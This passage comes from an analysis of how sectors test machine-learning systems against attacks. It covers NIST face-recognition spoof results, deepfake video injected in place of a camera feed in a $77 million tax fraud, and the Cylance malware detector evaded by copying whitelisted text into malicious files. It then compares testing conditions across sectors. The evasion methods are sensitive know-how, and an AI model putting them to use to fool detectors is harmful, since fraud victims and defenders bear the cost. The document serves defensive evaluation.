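| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

Different algorithms came first in different rows of the table, so no single product matched these results throughout. Only a small share of the 82 algorithms could detect attacks to a notable degree. All the attacks were publicly documented, but NIST named only those that several developers could detect. The unnamed attacks show that systems routinely tested against photos and masks can still have large weaknesses to other attacks.

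Every algorithm made more errors when the edges of the photo or tablet and the attacker's hands, the clues a guard would notice, were out of view. Averaging the scores of four of the better algorithms worked better than using the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack, which suggests that the algorithms had different weaknesses.

NIST also tests software that detects morphs, which are photos that blend two faces so that both people can use one passport. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, last updated in January 2026, compares how many morphs each algorithm misses when it wrongly flags 0.3% of genuine photos.

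### A tax fraud worth $77 million

The Chinese tax fraud, the only undisputed crime among the eight cases that Raff and colleagues reviewed, shows why buyers in this market take deception seriously. A government office used face recognition to approve invoices for payment. Criminals obtained photos of other people, made deepfakes that responded like a live person, and submitted invoices under the stolen identities. Raff and colleagues put the proceeds at $77 million, citing a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* article.

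An attacker who earns money from each success can afford many failures. If a fake costs $30 and works 7% of the time, the attacker breaks even when a success is worth about $430, and can then repeat the method with new photos. Someone who wants to sabotage one particular conveyor gains nothing from fooling others.

Fraud victims also tend to notice the missing money eventually, so a bank can count the cases and estimate how often attacks succeed and what they cost. This is much harder for an industrial plant.

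Attackers with money at stake also look for ways around the test. MITRE's ATLAS collection lists the tax fraud as a camera hijack, in which the attacker feeds the software prepared video in place of the camera's live picture. ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not cover this kind of attack, called an injection attack, because nobody presents anything to the camera. A system could have passed every test with photos and masks and still have paid the invoices. Raff and colleagues recommend registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key, which would protect the payments even if the face check failed.

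### How a test for injected video came about

Testing against injection attacks lagged behind testing against presentation attacks. In 2024, FIDO required suppliers of remote identity checks only to document their protection against injection, and laboratories only to check the documents. By February 2026, a specialist from the test laboratory Ingenium considered the detection of presentation attacks fairly mature. Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* describes injection as the industry's main fear for the year.

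In June 2026, iBeta began offering tests of injection attack detection based on a European specification from 2025. According to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a post the laboratory sponsored, the specification gives each attack points for the time, expertise and access it requires, and higher test levels include attacks with higher totals. If a new tool makes an attack easier, the attack's total falls and it moves to a lower level. An international standard should follow in 2027.

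David Yambay of iBeta said organisations had noticed the threat before they took it seriously, and that a $25 million deepfake fraud in Hong Kong was a turning point. He said customers were now asking for tests, partly because Europe was moving towards a deadline for suppliers to have taken them. iBeta has an interest in promoting this account, but it is a plausible explanation of how a test becomes routine: a large loss came first, then an agreed method, then pressure from buyers and regulators.

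### Antivirus software and the Cylance case

Antivirus software classifies files as harmful or harmless. Attackers produce new malware every day and can test it against an installed copy of the software.

In 2019, outside researchers deceived a malware detector from the US company Cylance. The product combined a learned model with a whitelist, a list of features of trusted programs that prevented false alarms. The researchers worked out the whitelist from the product and copied text that matched the whitelist into malicious files. The product then classified the files as harmless. The added text did not stop the malware from working, and no small perturbation budget applied, since malware authors can add as much text as they like.

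The researchers reported the weakness and Cylance fixed it. Raff and colleagues write that the fix reportedly included robust machine-learning methods, which were one of the few workable options. They also note that the trick was a rediscovery of Lowd and Meek's "good word" attack on spam filters.

Researchers have developed defences against attackers who add harmless text to malware to evade detection. One kind of detector lets a file's contents raise its suspicion score but never lower it, so the added text doesn't help. However, the detector also can't use harmless features to clear a legitimate program.

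Independent laboratories such as AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives regularly run antivirus products on recent malware and on harmless files, then publish detection and false-alarm rates. These tests show how well a product detects the malware criminals are using. They could easily miss a weakness like Cylance's, which was specific to one product and not known to have been exploited by any criminal. Most malware authors have less need for such weaknesses. Raff and colleagues note that ready-made "packing" tools, which disguise a program's contents, are an easier way to evade detectors.

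### Five conditions compared

| | Face verification | Malware detection | Factory inspection | Failure forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of attack | Regular, and missing money reveals many cases | Daily | Few known cases, though some may go unnoticed | Hardly any known cases |
| Who bears the loss | The bank, public agency or account holder | Mostly the customer, not the antivirus company | Mostly the plant, sometimes an injured user | Mostly the plant |
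| Agreed threat model | Yes for fakes shown to a camera, and recently for injected video | Largely: the attacker has the product and the malware must still work | No | No |
| Affordable standard test | Yes, in weeks or months | Yes, with regular public results | No | No |
| Buyer who demands it | Banks and some public bodies | Companies and consumers who compare results | Rarely | Rarely |

Four of the five conditions separate the first two sectors from the last two, so the table cannot show which of the four matters most. These conditions also influence one another. Frequent attacks cause losses, losses lead buyers to demand tests, and that demand makes it worthwhile for laboratories to develop them.

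The remaining condition, who bears the loss, explains less than one might expect. Antivirus companies submit to tests although they do not pay for most infections, and plants seldom ask for tests even though scrap and downtime are at their own expense. Customers who can compare products may put enough pressure on a supplier to accept testing, even if it is not legally responsible for their losses.

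Frequent attacks do not always create demand for protection. The defence-intelligence participant in Mink and colleagues' interviews saw attacks constantly, but clients often did not ask for protection. Injection attacks provide a more controlled comparison because they target the same products and buyers as attacks using photos and masks. Until there was an agreed method for testing injection attacks, FIDO's laboratories only checked documents. This suggests that known attacks and willing buyers do not lead to routine testing without an agreed method, although injection attacks were also newer, which may partly explain the difference.

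Factories also have a harder time sharing the cost of testing than these sectors do, a difference the table leaves out. Face-verification companies can sell one product to many banks because faces are much the same everywhere. If a test costs $50,000 and the supplier has 500 customers, each customer's share is $100. Magic Eye has one user, who would pay the whole amount. A supplier that sells the same inspection camera to hundreds of plants could divide the cost among more customers, but the plants inspect different parts, and a result for castings would reveal little about bottles.

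### A separate tradition

Most of this testing did not grow out of research on adversarial examples. Testers of face recognition systems limit the attacker's money, time and skill, rather than the size of the change to the image as computer-vision researchers do. They use known kinds of fakes and do not usually calculate the most damaging pattern. Many of the fakes are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, since a good mask or deepfake might also fool a person.

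Testers' backgrounds also differ. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* (2025) contrasts biometric specialists, who estimate how often an attack succeeds over many attempts, with IT security specialists, who check only whether they can get in. The new injection standard requires both kinds of expertise. Malware detection is closer to adversarial robustness research, which began partly with work on spam filters and malicious files. Cylance's reported use of robust methods appears to be a real case of that research reaching industry, but the routine public tests of malware detection rely on malware already in circulation.

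These sectors therefore show that companies will pay for tests against cheap, known tricks, but they provide little evidence that companies will buy adversarially trained models or certified defences. A plant could copy the format of these tests without using any of the mathematics from adversarial robustness research.

A plant worried about a dishonest foundry could take ten cracked castings, give them six surface finishes at up to $30 each, and photograph every combination 15 times, for a total of 900 attempts, as in iBeta's Level 1. Someone other than the model's supplier would choose the finishes, and the plant would also photograph sound castings to count false rejections. If no cracked casting passed, the rate at which each finish gets these ten castings past the model would probably be below 2%, although other cracks might behave differently.

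Failure forecasting is harder to test in this way because an attacker usually has to alter the data rather than hold something up to a sensor. The closest precedent is the injection test, in which specialists try to break into the whole system and the supplier passes if any part of the system stops them.
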